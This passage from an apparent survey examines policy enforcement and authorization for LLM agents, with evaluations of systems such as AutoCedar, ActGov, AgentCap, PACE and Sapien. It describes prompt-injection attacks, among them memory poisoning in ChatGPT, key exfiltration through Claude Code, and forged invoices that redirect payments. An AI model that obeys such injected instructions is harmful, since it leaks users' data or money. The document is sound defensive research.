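| 200 requirements with reference policies | Policy equivalent to the reference | 178 | 132 |
| 316 requests from three sets of requirements | Schema can express the request | 270 | 253 |
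| | Policy also decides it correctly | 268 | 109 |

In the test with reference policies, both methods received the correct schema, so a mistake like the one about band members could not occur. AutoCedar completed 197 of the 200 cases, and the solver certified that all 197 policies passed their own checks. The 19 that differed from the reference therefore all had a faulty target. Seventeen of them had the more dangerous kind of error, in which a floor forced the policy to allow requests that the reference denies.

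In the test with 316 requests, each method also had to write its own schema. Most of AutoCedar's advantage came from iTrust, a set of healthcare requirements. Direct generation used such broad categories there that it correctly decided only 51 of the 189 requests it could express. On the course-registration and conference requirements, direct generation correctly decided 58 of 64 requests, while AutoCedar correctly decided 89 of 89.

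Vatsa and colleagues have not yet evaluated AutoCedar with human reviewers. CedarBench needed no reviewer, and a language model was presumably the reviewer in the other two tests, as it was in the album run. A model that reviews another model's work may share its misreadings, although AutoCedar can use different models for the two roles. The researchers also showed 14 people excerpts from both methods' policies, and they preferred AutoCedar's in 82 of 98 answers. That test compared finished policies, so it doesn't show whether people would catch a bad condition during review.

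### How well people review formal rules

Evidence from related tasks suggests that a human reviewer would not be a dependable safeguard either. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether a formal specification guaranteed that a team would win a simulated game of capture the flag. They chose the right answer out of three 45% of the time on average. They tended to approve specifications, and were wrong more often than right about those that allowed the team to lose. Participants who knew formal methods scored higher, but were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Translating the symbols into English made no significant difference.

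In an earlier study, Vatsa and colleagues found a similar problem with cloud policies. They showed 41 people two policies that looked different but allowed exactly the same requests. Only 18 recognised that the change had added no access, and only 16 that it had removed none. With a summary that software had derived from the policies' exact meaning, 39 answered the first question correctly and 38 the second. Everyone did the task first without the summary, so practice may account for a little of the improvement.

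AutoCedar's reviewers see one short condition at a time next to its source sentence. This should make their job easier, but it could also hide problems that appear only when someone considers the whole app. For example, a reviewer who checks `principal.isProducer` against "The producer may also download any track" may well approve it without thinking of other albums.

### Deriving rules from possible harms

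AutoCedar also cannot formalize a requirement that nobody wrote down. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts with the harm an agent could cause. It adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety method used in aviation and other high-risk fields. STPA looks for dangerous interactions between the parts of a system, even when each part works as designed.

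Their example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. It can list events, update them and send emails. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a meeting with a colleague, Bob. The agent moves the meeting and tells Bob the reason. No attacker is involved, and each tool does what it should. The analysis has five steps:

1. **Identify the people affected.** These are the user and the other people invited to the events.
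2. **List what they value, and turn each value into a possible loss.** The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The others value timely notice, so another loss is learning of a change too late.
3. **Find behaviour that could cause each loss.** For example, the agent might include private details in an email.
4. **Decide which losses matter enough to prevent, and write requirements.** Notifications must leave out private information unless the user authorises it, and the agent must promptly tell everyone invited about a change.
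5. **Turn the requirements into precise specifications.** Event details are private to the people invited, and no email may contain data that is private from its recipient. After each update, the agent must immediately send one email to every person invited.

The privacy specification is an information-flow rule, and the notification specification is a rule about the sequence of calls. Doshi and colleagues then sort actions into those the system blocks, requires, permits without asking, or permits only after the user confirms. By Schneider's argument, a monitor that can only refuse calls could not guarantee that the notifications are sent.

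The rules can also conflict. One cautious option in the paper would ban all email after the agent has listed the user's events. But the agent has to list events to find a scheduling conflict, so this ban would block the notifications that the other specification requires.

To check that the rules work together, the researchers described the agent in Alloy, a tool that searches every possible run up to a fixed length. Alloy quickly found leaks when the rules were left out but none when they were included, and the agent could still reschedule an event and notify people. This result applies only to a simplified description of the agent and to runs within the fixed length. The researchers have not yet built the software to enforce the rules. Enforcement would also depend on each tool correctly labelling its data as private or public.

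In a follow-up study, *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) tested how far this approach extends by writing a policy for an agent that handles medical records. An automated version of STPA produced 5,138 candidate requirements, so they took a random sample of 4% and condensed it. They combined the result with 50 rules that GPT-5.2 had drafted to get a policy of 88 rules. STPA can suggest harms that nobody had thought of, but somebody still has to choose among thousands of suggestions, and here much of that choice was random.

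Hong and colleagues then examined these rules along with those for τ²-bench's airline agent and an in-car assistant. Of the 126 rules that applied to the agents' behaviour, ordinary program code could enforce 93, and 88 of those needed only simple checks, such as whether a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. The other 33 concerned things such as tone, made-up information, the order of a conversation and common sense. For example, the airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and code cannot reliably recognise every way of asking. A developer could block compensation until the customer types the exact word "compensation", but this would change the rule.

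### Translation without a reviewed target

In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used a language model to translate the 88-rule medical policy into Cedar. Cedar's tools check the result for errors, contradictions and rules that have no effect, and another model judges whether it matches the English text. Neither this method nor AWS's translation feature uses approved floors or ceilings. The AWS feature checks for policies that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. General checks like these are unlikely to catch a slip like the one in AWS's $500 refund example.

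Mondl and colleagues applied their policy to recordings of the medical agent. In one set of 300 ordinary tasks, the agent tried to change a record in 84, and the policy would have blocked it in 79 of those. They present this as evidence that the policy covers more rules than the 23 that Hong and colleagues had coded by hand. But these tasks weren't designed to provoke violations, so the translated rules may be too strict. The paper doesn't measure how often the agent can still finish its work under the policy, so it can't show whether they are.

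### ActGov: a model proposes, a solver looks for breaches

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) goes further and has a language model devise the rules from tool descriptions, examples of legitimate tasks and records of past attacks. The rules specify which tools a task may use, which actions are never allowed, and when the agent must first get approval or meet some other condition.

To make these rules checkable, ActGov reduces every tool call to a record whose fields each have a short list of possible values. For an email, one field gives the origin of the recipient's address, such as the user's request, a trusted file or untrusted text. Before deployment, an SMT solver searches for a record *r* and a decision *v* that follow the rules but break a fixed security requirement, or invariant:

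∃ *r*, *v*: Rules(*r*, *v*) ∧ ¬Invariant(*r*, *v*)

Suppose an invariant forbids sending data to an address taken from untrusted text, but the proposed rules allow any email when the task involves email. The solver would return a record with an untrusted address and the decision "allow", and the model would revise the rules. When the solver finds no more breaches, an administrator reviews the rules and ActGov locks them. While the agent works, ordinary code applies the rules without calling the solver.

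The proof covers every possible record, but it doesn't show that a record describes the call correctly. A language model fills in some of the fields, including the origin of an argument. If it marks an attacker's address as coming from the user, the rules may allow the email even though the proof is still valid. Limiting the model to a few fixed answers gives it fewer ways to be wrong, but a single wrong answer can still let an attack succeed.

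Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer suite in which legitimate tasks often depend on outside instructions. They developed the rules on half of each suite's attack cases and tested them on the other half. The table gives the results for DeepSeek-v4-pro, along with those for Progent, an earlier system that restricts tool names and arguments. Utility is for tasks with no attack:

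| Defence | AgentDojo utility | AgentDojo attack success | AgentDyn utility | AgentDyn attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 6.1% | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| Progent | 81.6% | 0.8% | 21.7% | 1.4% |
| ActGov | 75.5% | 0.0% | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| ActGov, with rules from the other suite | 22.4% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% |

ActGov's clearest advantage over Progent is on AgentDyn, where it preserved far more utility. On AgentDojo, it stopped the few attacks that Progent let through but completed fewer tasks. Its rules worked poorly on unfamiliar tasks, partly because some were written for situations in one suite. For example, one rule active only on AgentDyn stops the agent from checking a bank balance after a payment unless the task requires it.

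In these tests, the model had ten rounds to refine the rules, and people reviewed them. A reduced version used five rounds, half as much development data and no human review. Utility on AgentDyn fell from 60.0% to 53.3% with the best rule-writing model, and to around 30% with two others. Attack success stayed at or below 0.7%. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the human review contributed.

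The solver cannot correct this tendency to block too much, because a policy that blocked every call would satisfy an invariant that only forbids actions. In AutoCedar's terms, such an invariant is a ceiling with no floor. ActGov relies on trial runs and reviewers to find legitimate actions that its rules forbid. With AutoCedar's floors, the solver checks for such actions too, but a floor based on a misread requirement forces the policy to allow something it should deny.

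All these methods combine a mechanical check with judgements that it takes for granted:

| Method | What software verifies | What rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| AutoCedar | The policy lies between the floors and the ceilings | A person or a model decides whether the schema, map and conditions match the requirements |
| STPA, as Doshi and colleagues use it | No run of the simplified agent, up to a fixed length, breaks the specifications | People decide which losses matter and how to specify them, and tool providers label the data |
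| Translation by Mondl and colleagues | The policy is valid, and its rules do not contradict each other | A model decides whether the policy matches the text |
| ActGov | No possible record leads to a decision that breaks an invariant | People choose the invariants and review the rules, and a model fills in part of each record |

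## AgentCap and PACE: permissions drawn from the user's request

A shop can write its agent's refund rules in advance because it knows what the agent is for, but a general assistant has no fixed job. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, give the example of a tool that sends money. The assistant needs it when the user wants to refund someone, but not when she wants a summary of her inbox. A standing rule that allows the tool exposes her money to theft during the summary task, and one that forbids it blocks the refund.

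One response, used in *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025), is to prepare for each kind of request during development, but this requires developers to foresee what users will want. The systems in this section instead use the request itself to determine what to allow.

### A new policy for each request

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system in which a language model writes the policy. Conseca gives the model the user's request, the tool descriptions and any context the developer trusts, such as file names and colleagues' email addresses. It withholds the contents of emails and files, so an attacker cannot use them to influence the policy. Ordinary code then checks each of the agent's actions against the policy.

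In one example, Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The resulting policy forbids deleting email and allows sending it only from Alice, with "urgent" in the subject line, to an address containing `@work.com`. According to the model's explanation, recipients must come from the company's list, but its rule would also accept `eve@work.com.example.net`, an address outside the company.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 office tasks with Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model. The agent completed 14.0 tasks on average with no policy, 12.0 with Conseca and none with a fixed policy that banned all changes. They also planted an email with a request to forward messages about security vulnerabilities to an employee. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had told the agent to perform the tasks in her urgent emails.

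Conseca's policy stays the same throughout a task. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model also writes the first policy, but it can propose changes after reading tool results. Those results may contain an injection, so an SMT solver compares the old and new policies, much as in Cedar's analysis. Progent automatically applies a change that permits no new calls, and treats any other change as an expansion that needs approval.

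On AgentDojo, 6% of changes needed approval. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o, but Shi and colleagues had set it to approve every expansion, to imitate a careless user, so the solver's check blocked nothing in this test. The low attack success rate shows that the policies were usually good, but it doesn't show that approvals protect the user.

### AgentCap: a permission for one call

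*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes AgentCap, a system that bases permissions less on the user's request. A developer writes the policy in advance, and the agent must obtain a new capability for every tool call. Each capability is a signed token that software can check for forgery. In the sample banking policy, the rule for sending money permits two purposes, paying a bill and sending a payment, and requires a trust score of at least 0.8.

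When the agent asks to send money, AgentCap makes seven checks in this order:

1. AgentCap has not already cut the agent off for suspicious behaviour.
2. The policy covers the tool.
3. The protected arguments, here the recipient, have an acceptable source. A recipient that appears in the user's request passes, but one found only in untrusted text fails.
4. The purpose that the model declares is one that the rule permits.
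5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent already holds every prerequisite permission, here the one for checking the balance.
7. The new permission would not complete a forbidden combination with others the agent holds.

If the call passes, AgentCap issues a token that names the agent, session, action, resource and declared purpose. Under the sample rule, the token expires after 30 seconds and covers one call. A gateway in front of the tool then checks the token's signature, expiry time and remaining budget. It also checks that nobody has revoked the token and that it matches the agent and the call.

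The fourth check is weak against a hijacked model, which can simply declare that it is paying a bill. Only the third check uses the content of the user's request, and it does so only to validate the recipient, not to create the authority to pay.

The trust score can also penalize honest mistakes. It starts at 0.8 by default, and each refusal reduces it by 30%. One refusal would lower it to 0.56, too low for the agent to make a payment under the sample rule. Each normal result closes only 1% of the gap to a perfect score, so the agent would need 79 normal results before it could make payments again.

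Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, a suite of 1,054 attacks that try to harm the user directly or steal data:

| Suite and model | Attack success without AgentCap | Attack success with AgentCap | Utility under attack without AgentCap | Utility under attack with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 73.6% | 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0.0% | 75.7% | 75.0% |
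| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 74.1% | 69.9% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0.0% | 73.0% | 69.9% |

AgentCap reduced utility by 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points when no attack was present. Some of the remaining attacks only changed the agent's written answer, which no check on tool calls can prevent. Others used an argument that the policy did not protect or a data field that nobody had labelled.

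These results come from one run per condition. The researchers also wrote the policies after reading the descriptions of the test tasks, an advantage the developer of a general assistant would not have. They froze the policies before the tests and did not write rules against particular attacks.

They have not yet tested adaptive attackers, who study a defence and change their methods to get around it. Such an attacker could look for the unprotected arguments and unlabelled fields that let some of the fixed attacks through.

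### PACE: compiling the request into a capability

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives authority from the authenticated request, meaning a message the software has verified came from the user. A program with fixed rules, not a language model, compiles this message into a capability by combining the kinds of action the request calls for and the arguments it specifies with the organisation's policy and the tool descriptions. The capability limits the purpose, resources, arguments and budget, as well as how many times agents can pass it on, and it has an expiry time. Nothing the agent reads or writes can widen it.

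Before each call, PACE takes these steps:

1. It freezes the call's arguments so that they cannot change after the check, and records where each one came from.
2. It works out the call's concrete effects, such as a payment from one account to another.
3. The path check looks for a route by which untrusted or secret data could reach a harmful effect. If it finds one, it proposes a way to cut the route, which usually means blocking the call.
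4. The effect check compares the effects with the capability. Its nine tests include whether the request authorises the action, whether the arguments fit, whether data would reach the wrong people and whether the budget is sufficient.

The path check would block much legitimate work, so in the version Li and colleagues tested, a successful effect check overrides it. That version also allows some low-impact calls that fail a test, and can repair a call without rechecking it. The full guarantee, which includes the path check, applies to a stricter version they did not test.

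The evaluation tested PACE on eight benchmarks with three models and compared it with other defences. Across 79 comparisons, each covering one type of attack and one model, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 and tied for the lowest in 14. It reduced utility by less than three percentage points on the full benchmarks. PACE's attack success rate was sometimes high even where it was the lowest, with one group of InjecAgent attacks succeeding 30.8% of the time against gpt-5.6-luna.

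In an ablation, the researchers switched parts of PACE on and off on 1,167 cases, using the model Qwen-3.8-27B. A third part, called boundary adaptation, mainly reduces unnecessary refusals. The table shows the results for AgentDojo and AgentDyn:

| Active parts | AgentDojo attack success | AgentDojo utility | AgentDyn attack success | AgentDyn utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% | 25.0% | 66.7% |
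| Path check | 0.0% | 13.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Effect check | 0.0% | 64.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| Boundary adaptation | 33.3% | 76.8% | 23.3% | 66.7% |
| All three | 0.0% | 67.2% | 0.0% | 33.3% |

The path check blocked attacks mostly by keeping the agent from completing its tasks. The effect check was almost as secure and preserved much more utility, so the comparison with the user's request accounts for most of the system's benefit. But the complete system halved utility on these AgentDyn cases.

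Unlike AgentCap's developers, Li and colleagues ran a small adaptive test. A language model rewrote each injection up to 50 times based on how the agent and the defence had responded. The attacks succeeded in 21 of 30 cases against an undefended agent and in none against PACE. With so few cases, the true success rate against PACE could still be as high as 11%.

They had also selected only attacks that went beyond what the request authorised. When they checked the calls that AgentDojo's attackers want, 254 of 629 passed the authorisation test. The adaptive test left out banking, where 84 of 144 passed. PACE's other tests may stop some of these calls, but the request alone is often not enough to tell an attacker's payment from the user's.

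### Handing a narrower permission to another agent

An agent may need to pass part of its authority to another agent. Macaroons, a token design that Arnar Birgisson and colleagues presented in 2014, let the holder of a token narrow its permissions without contacting the service that issued it. Macaroons use HMAC, a function that computes a short code from a key and a message. Nobody can compute the code without the key or recover the key from the code.

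The service keeps a secret key *K* and issues a token with an identifier and the code *s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier). To add the condition "only until 5 pm", the first agent computes *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, condition) and passes the identifier, the condition and *s*₁ to the second agent, but not *s*₀. The second agent can add further conditions in the same way, but it cannot remove the first one without *s*₀. The service uses *K* to recompute the whole chain and then checks every condition.

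AgentCap builds on this idea but uses digital signatures. The second agent's token must have the same action and resource as the first agent's. Its budget must be no larger (*b′* ≤ *b*), its expiry time no later (*e′* ≤ *e*), and it must permit fewer further handovers. In tests, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to expand a delegated permission or reuse it in an unrelated session. But its tokens have no field for a payee, so the first agent cannot use one to restrict the second to paying a particular supplier.

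Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave delegation between separately run agents to future work. A company that receives a token from another company can verify its signature with a public key, but it must also decide whether to trust the issuer's policy, and the two must agree on what each action means. The receiving company's gateway would also need up-to-date information about revoked tokens and spent budgets. If the two companies kept separate counts, a token that allows one payment could be used for two.

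### "Pay this month's invoices from the folder"

Suppose the office worker gives her agent this instruction. The payees and amounts appear only in the files, which outsiders wrote. One of the files could be a forged invoice with an attacker's account number.

Conseca has to write its policy before anyone opens the folder, so the policy must either allow payments to any account or block the task. Progent can propose new payment rules after the agent reads the files, but its solver classifies a rule based on a forged invoice as the same kind of policy expansion as one based on a genuine invoice. AgentCap refuses every payment under its sample rule because the recipients appear only in untrusted text. The developer could mark the files as trusted, but then the forged invoice would pass too.

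Sapien's policies can be tighter because they can refer to the results of earlier calls. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", its policy lets the agent pay only Acme, only an amount on the list of invoices, and only after reading that list. For the folder, a similar policy could require every payee and amount to come from one of the files. This would block an account number that the agent invented or found in an unrelated email. In *ToolFence* (2026), a language model judge accepts values copied from a tool's output only under conditions set by the user's request. Neither approach rules out paying a forged invoice in the folder, because the user told the agent to pay what it finds there.

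Sapien can also leave part of a policy unwritten until the agent has read a source the user named, such as an online to-do list. A language model then writes the remaining rules from that source. Tiffany and colleagues argue that the user has delegated the task to the list as if its text were part of her request, and that an attacker who can edit the list could simply add malicious tasks. Trusting the source this way is reasonable for a list that only the user can edit, but not for a folder that receives files from suppliers.

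They tested Sapien by assuming that an attacker already controlled the agent and checking whether the policy allowed any way to reach the attacker's goal. Sapien's policies ruled out 93 to 95% of the attacks in AgentDojo, depending on the model, compared with 83 to 87% for a simple list of permitted tools. They also tested it on Toolathlon, a suite of longer tasks, with attacks that misused the tools and data each task needed. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Sapien's task-specific policies ruled out 65% of these attacks, compared with 32% for the list.

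The company could add standing rules to the policy for the invoices. This table shows what a list of known bank accounts and a cap of 2,000 per payment would each do with five files:

| File | What it is | Known accounts only | Cap of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acme, 1,200, usual account | Genuine invoice | Pay | Pay |
| Acme, 1,200, usual account | Second copy of the same invoice | Pay | Pay |
| New printer, 300, new account | Genuine invoice | Block | Pay |
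| Acme, 1,900, new account | Forged invoice | Block | Pay |
| Landlord, 6,000, usual account | Genuine invoice | Pay | Block |

The list stops the forgery but also blocks the new printer. The list must contain account numbers, not just names, because the forged invoice uses Acme's name. Someone has to keep it up to date, and an attacker can target that step by claiming Acme has changed banks. The cap limits the loss from each mistake but lets the forgery through and blocks the rent. Neither rule stops the second copy, because detecting it would require a record of past payments.

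The worker could also give a more precise instruction, such as "pay only suppliers we have paid before". *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports that such details help. In one clean-up task, a permission checker blocked an action once the request restricted it by ownership. In 384 runs with explicit rules, three coding products proposed no unauthorised actions. But the worker has to think of the exceptions before she knows what is in the folder.

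### Asking the user

The agent could pay automatically when a file passes both rules and ask the worker about the rest. She would then get three questions instead of five, but the second copy would still go through.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that a confirmation question describe the action's actual effect rather than ask "continue?". A worker who sees "Pay 1,900 to Acme at an account you have never used" has a reason to telephone Acme that "Continue paying invoices?" would not give.

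People who see too many such questions may stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Tsai and Bagdasarian, citing research on smartphone permissions, warn that manual confirmation can tire users and lead them to grant too many permissions. They expect policies tailored to each task to cause much less fatigue, but haven't tested this, because their prototype never asks the user anything. Progent's figure of 6% shows that software can reduce the number of questions, but it doesn't measure whether people answer the remaining ones carefully.

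Some designs therefore ask the user less often. Sapien sends its refusals back to the agent, which can try another way to complete the task. Coding products often let a second language model decide whether to approve an action, which makes security depend on a language model again.

### When a policy matches a request

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes a standard for translating requests into policies. The request *N* and the policy *P* should agree on every decision. For every action *a* and every situation *s* that the system can reach:

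*N* permits *a* in *s* ⇔ *P* permits *a* in *s*

No program can check this directly, because *N* is in ordinary language and can be ambiguous. A language model can estimate whether the two agree, but the estimate may be wrong. The paper identifies three open problems that researchers would have to solve to get closer to the standard.

**Grounding** means defining the terms in the request. For the invoices, "this month" could refer to the date of issue, arrival or payment due. The request also leaves open which folder the worker means and whether a payment reminder counts as an invoice. Until someone settles these points, the request has no definite meaning for the policy to match.

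**Checkability** is the problem of comparing the request and the policy reliably once the terms are clear. Restricting what both can contain could help. For example, the worker could fill in a form with the payees, the dates and a maximum amount, and the policy could use only those fields. AutoCedar similarly limits what has to be checked at once by asking a reviewer to approve one short condition at a time. But a form that covers every task would make a general assistant much less convenient.

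**Synthesis** is the problem of producing the policy with a known limit on how far it can differ from the request. The method must also update the policy as the task changes, for example when the worker adds, "Leave Acme out until they correct the March bill." According to the paper, existing translation methods typically rely on a language model's output without validating it. PACE's compiler always gives the same result for the same input, but Li and colleagues must assume that it interprets the request correctly. They developed PACE's policies for each benchmark using the format of the tasks, but ordinary users do not write in a fixed format.

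Even if all three problems were solved, the reference monitor could not identify the forged invoice. The worker wants to pay only what the company owes, and a policy could state that condition exactly, but to apply it the monitor would need evidence from outside the folder, such as a purchase order or a call to Acme.

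## Attacks on deployed agents: where the checks were missing

A reference monitor can work correctly and still let the agent pay the forged invoice. But in many attacks that researchers have demonstrated on commercial agents, the product had no suitable check or had one in the wrong place.

### Eleven attacks and five principles

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven attacks on products such as ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot and the coding agents Cursor, Devin and Claude Code. In each, an outsider's text led the agent to leak data or do something else its user had not asked for. The paper lists which of five security principles each product violated. Its summary table and its descriptions of the attacks disagree in three cases, so this table gives both counts:

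| Principle | What it requires | Attacks, by summary table | Attacks, by descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | Secrets do not reach outsiders, and outsiders' text does not steer trusted actions | 11 | 11 |
| Least privilege | The agent has only the permissions its task needs | 6 | 7 |
| Complete mediation | Every action passes the reference monitor | 3 | 4 |
| Tamper resistance | Attackers cannot alter the trusted computing base | 2 | 3 |
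| Human weak link | The design allows for people who misread prompts, misconfigure policies or write bugs | 2 | 1 |

The information-flow result is less striking than it looks, because every attack in the study began with an outsider's instructions, and the paper treats following those instructions as a violation. The other counts depend on judgement. For example, the attack on Cursor worked only if the developer had turned off confirmation prompts, but the paper does not list the human weak link for that attack.

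The paper calls the eleven attacks representative. An earlier report on them, *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), says they were chosen to illustrate the variety of vulnerabilities. Ten of them come from the blog of Johann Rehberger, who co-wrote that report. The cases therefore show what can go wrong in real products, but not how often each kind of failure happens.

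*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined a less selective sample of 295 GitHub security advisories for software related to language models. The most common flaws were familiar injection bugs, in which a program runs an outsider's text as code or as a command. The study found no kind of coding flaw specific to language models, but it sorted the advisories by a standard list of software weaknesses, which may be poorly suited to revealing new kinds.

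### A chatbot's memory and an approved command

ChatGPT's Memories feature stores information about the user for later conversations. In 2024, Rehberger showed that an untrusted document or website could make the Mac app save an attacker's instruction as a memory. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server. An injection in an email normally affects one task, but this one kept working after the user moved on to other tasks.

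The app mainly failed at tamper resistance, because it treated its memory as a trusted record of the user's wishes but let untrusted text change it. The paper also lists violations of least privilege, because the app could contact any server whether or not the user's request called for it, and of information flow, because private conversations reached an outsider.

In the second case, from 2025, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asked the developer for approval before running many shell commands that could send data to unknown servers. But it ran one network command that could also send data out without asking. A hidden instruction in a code file could therefore lead the agent to leak secret keys from the developer's computer.

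The paper attributes this to failures of least privilege and information flow. The agent did not need unrestricted use of the command, and nothing stopped the keys from leaving. The paper does not list complete mediation as a failure, but whether it was one depends on what counts as an action. The command was on the approved list, but no check covered the data it sent.

The paper argues that its principles, if implemented, could have prevented the eleven attacks. This is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by building the defences and repeating the attacks. Some of the defences they suggest would make the products less useful. To stop one attack, they propose requiring the user's consent before an agent copies text from a web page into a terminal. They acknowledge that this would restrict the agent and leave the user to decide which instructions are safe. For an attack on ChatGPT's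 browsing agent, they recommend sandboxing or information-flow control, but say that building such a mechanism for language models is an open problem.

### What agent frameworks leave to developers

Many developers build agents with a framework, a library that supplies the agent loop and runs the tool calls. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined whether three frameworks check a call's actual arguments before running it. The "capability gates" in the title are lists of available tools, not capabilities in the sense of unforgeable references.

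Suppose a shop gives its agent a refund tool, and a hidden instruction leads the agent to request a refund of 150 to an outsider's account:

| Check | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exposing the tool | Does this agent have a refund tool? | Pass |
| Checking the format | Is the amount a number and the account a piece of text? | Pass |
| Authorising the call | May this agent refund this amount to this account? | Refuse |

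If a framework makes only the first two checks, the model's output determines who gets the money. Meta's support assistant had a similar gap because its reset tool accepted any email address the requester supplied.

The audit covered fixed versions of the public source code for LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment services. By default, all three controlled which tools an agent could use, but none authorised individual calls by their arguments:

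- **LangChain and LangGraph** found the tool by name, usually checked the format of its input, and ran it. Developers could add a step for human approval, but it was not on by default.
- **LlamaIndex** checked that the tool existed and called it with the model's arguments. A person approved a call only if the tool's author had written that step.
- **Stripe's toolkit** let developers limit the available actions and the permissions of the access key. Within those limits, it passed on the amount, currency and customer that the model chose.

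Mellafe Zuvic did not test live services or inspect Stripe's remote server, which may make further checks. The audit describes the gap as a default that developers need to know about, not as a specific vulnerability. Developers can close it by putting a gateway like AWS's in front of the tools.

The audit also presents a checker called ScopeGate, which compares each call with rules that the operator wrote and the model cannot change. In a simulated payment system, LangChain ran a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an unapproved account, but ScopeGate refused the same call. ScopeGate blocked all 48 unauthorised calls in a prepared set and all 29 that a language model attempted over 40 rounds of feedback. It allowed all ten legitimate calls in another test.

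An earlier version of ScopeGate allowed a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special numeric value in programming languages. The check tested whether the amount exceeded the spending limit, and that test is always false for this value. ScopeGate now requires a finite number within the permitted range. Like the shop's Cedar rule, the limit still applies to each call separately.

The missing check matters more for some models than others. In a related test of 27 models, the injections presented the forbidden action as necessary for the user's task. Cheaper models attempted it 60.3% of the time on average, compared with 18.9% for flagship models. Mellafe Zuvic gives no confidence interval for the difference, and both groups included models with unusually high rates.

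### Changes since the audit

LangChain has since added options for checking calls, but none is on by default. According to LangChain's *Human in the loop*, developers must add the approval step themselves and list the tools that need it. They can also supply a function that checks a call's arguments, for example to pause only refunds above 200. Calls to unlisted tools run without review, the opposite of the default Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

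The function that checks whether a call needs review runs again after the reviewer answers. If the second check shows that review is no longer needed, the tool runs even if the reviewer rejected the call. For example, a shop might require approval once the day's refunds exceed a limit. If the total resets at midnight while a request is awaiting review, the shop could issue a refund that its employee rejected.

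Version 1.5.0 of LangChain adds a test feature that blocks calls based on a model's assessment of risk instead of a fixed policy. LangChain's *Changelog* (2026) dates the JavaScript version to 11 November. The findings on LlamaIndex and Stripe apply to the versions that Mellafe Zuvic inspected.

A separate audit in August, *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026), ran LangGraph with a scripted agent and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. None of the three had built-in authorisation by default. Dantuluri and Sundi both work for a company that sells access controls for agents, but their result for LangGraph agrees with the earlier audit.

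They also examined the specification for MCP, the standard for connecting agents to tools. The specification ties each access token to a particular server, but does not require permissions to narrow when one agent delegates to another. Many servers do not meet even these requirements. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers, over 40% of which offered tools without authenticating callers.

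### A rule at one level and a check at another

An operator can add checks to every tool call and still miss the action a rule is about. Suppose the worker tells her coding agent, "Do not share the report." This is what a monitor might see at different levels if the agent ran a script that uploads files:

| Where the monitor runs | What it sees | What it cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | A request to run `publish.sh` | What the script will do |
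| Operating system | A program reads the report and opens a network connection | Whether the recipient is allowed to have the report |
| Network | Encrypted data going to a server | Which file the data came from |

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a semantic gap between the broad request an agent receives and the low-level actions it takes. In ordinary software, different layers enforce different rules. An operating system can control which files a browser may write, while the browser controls which websites receive its cookies. An agent turns a request directly into actions, with no fixed layer in between to enforce such rules.

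Restricting one tool may not prevent an outcome if the agent can bring it about with another. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) listed 599 outcomes, such as reading a password file or deleting a file outside the project, and worked out which ones coding agents could bring about. OpenCode's Plan mode restricts the file-editing tool but leaves the agent a shell, and the agent could reach the same 537 outcomes as in the normal Build mode. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the shell, which reduced the number of reachable outcomes from 552 to 76.

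A monitor in the operating system can observe what a script does, but someone has to translate a rule into files and commands before the monitor can check it. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied instruction files from 64 popular software projects and found 1,127 rules that software could check by observing the system or its files. Only 26.4% of these rules gave all the necessary details. For example, "Run the full test suite before committing" does not specify which command runs the tests. Most of the other rules depended on knowledge of the project, and some on the current task.

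In ActPlane, the agent translates such rules because it has already read the project, and the operating system's kernel enforces them. The agent can add restrictions but cannot weaken rules the operator has already loaded. Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane on 114 recorded violations, some hidden inside scripts. It detected the violation and got the agent to comply in 86 cases, compared with 38 to 44 for three systems that checked only tool calls.

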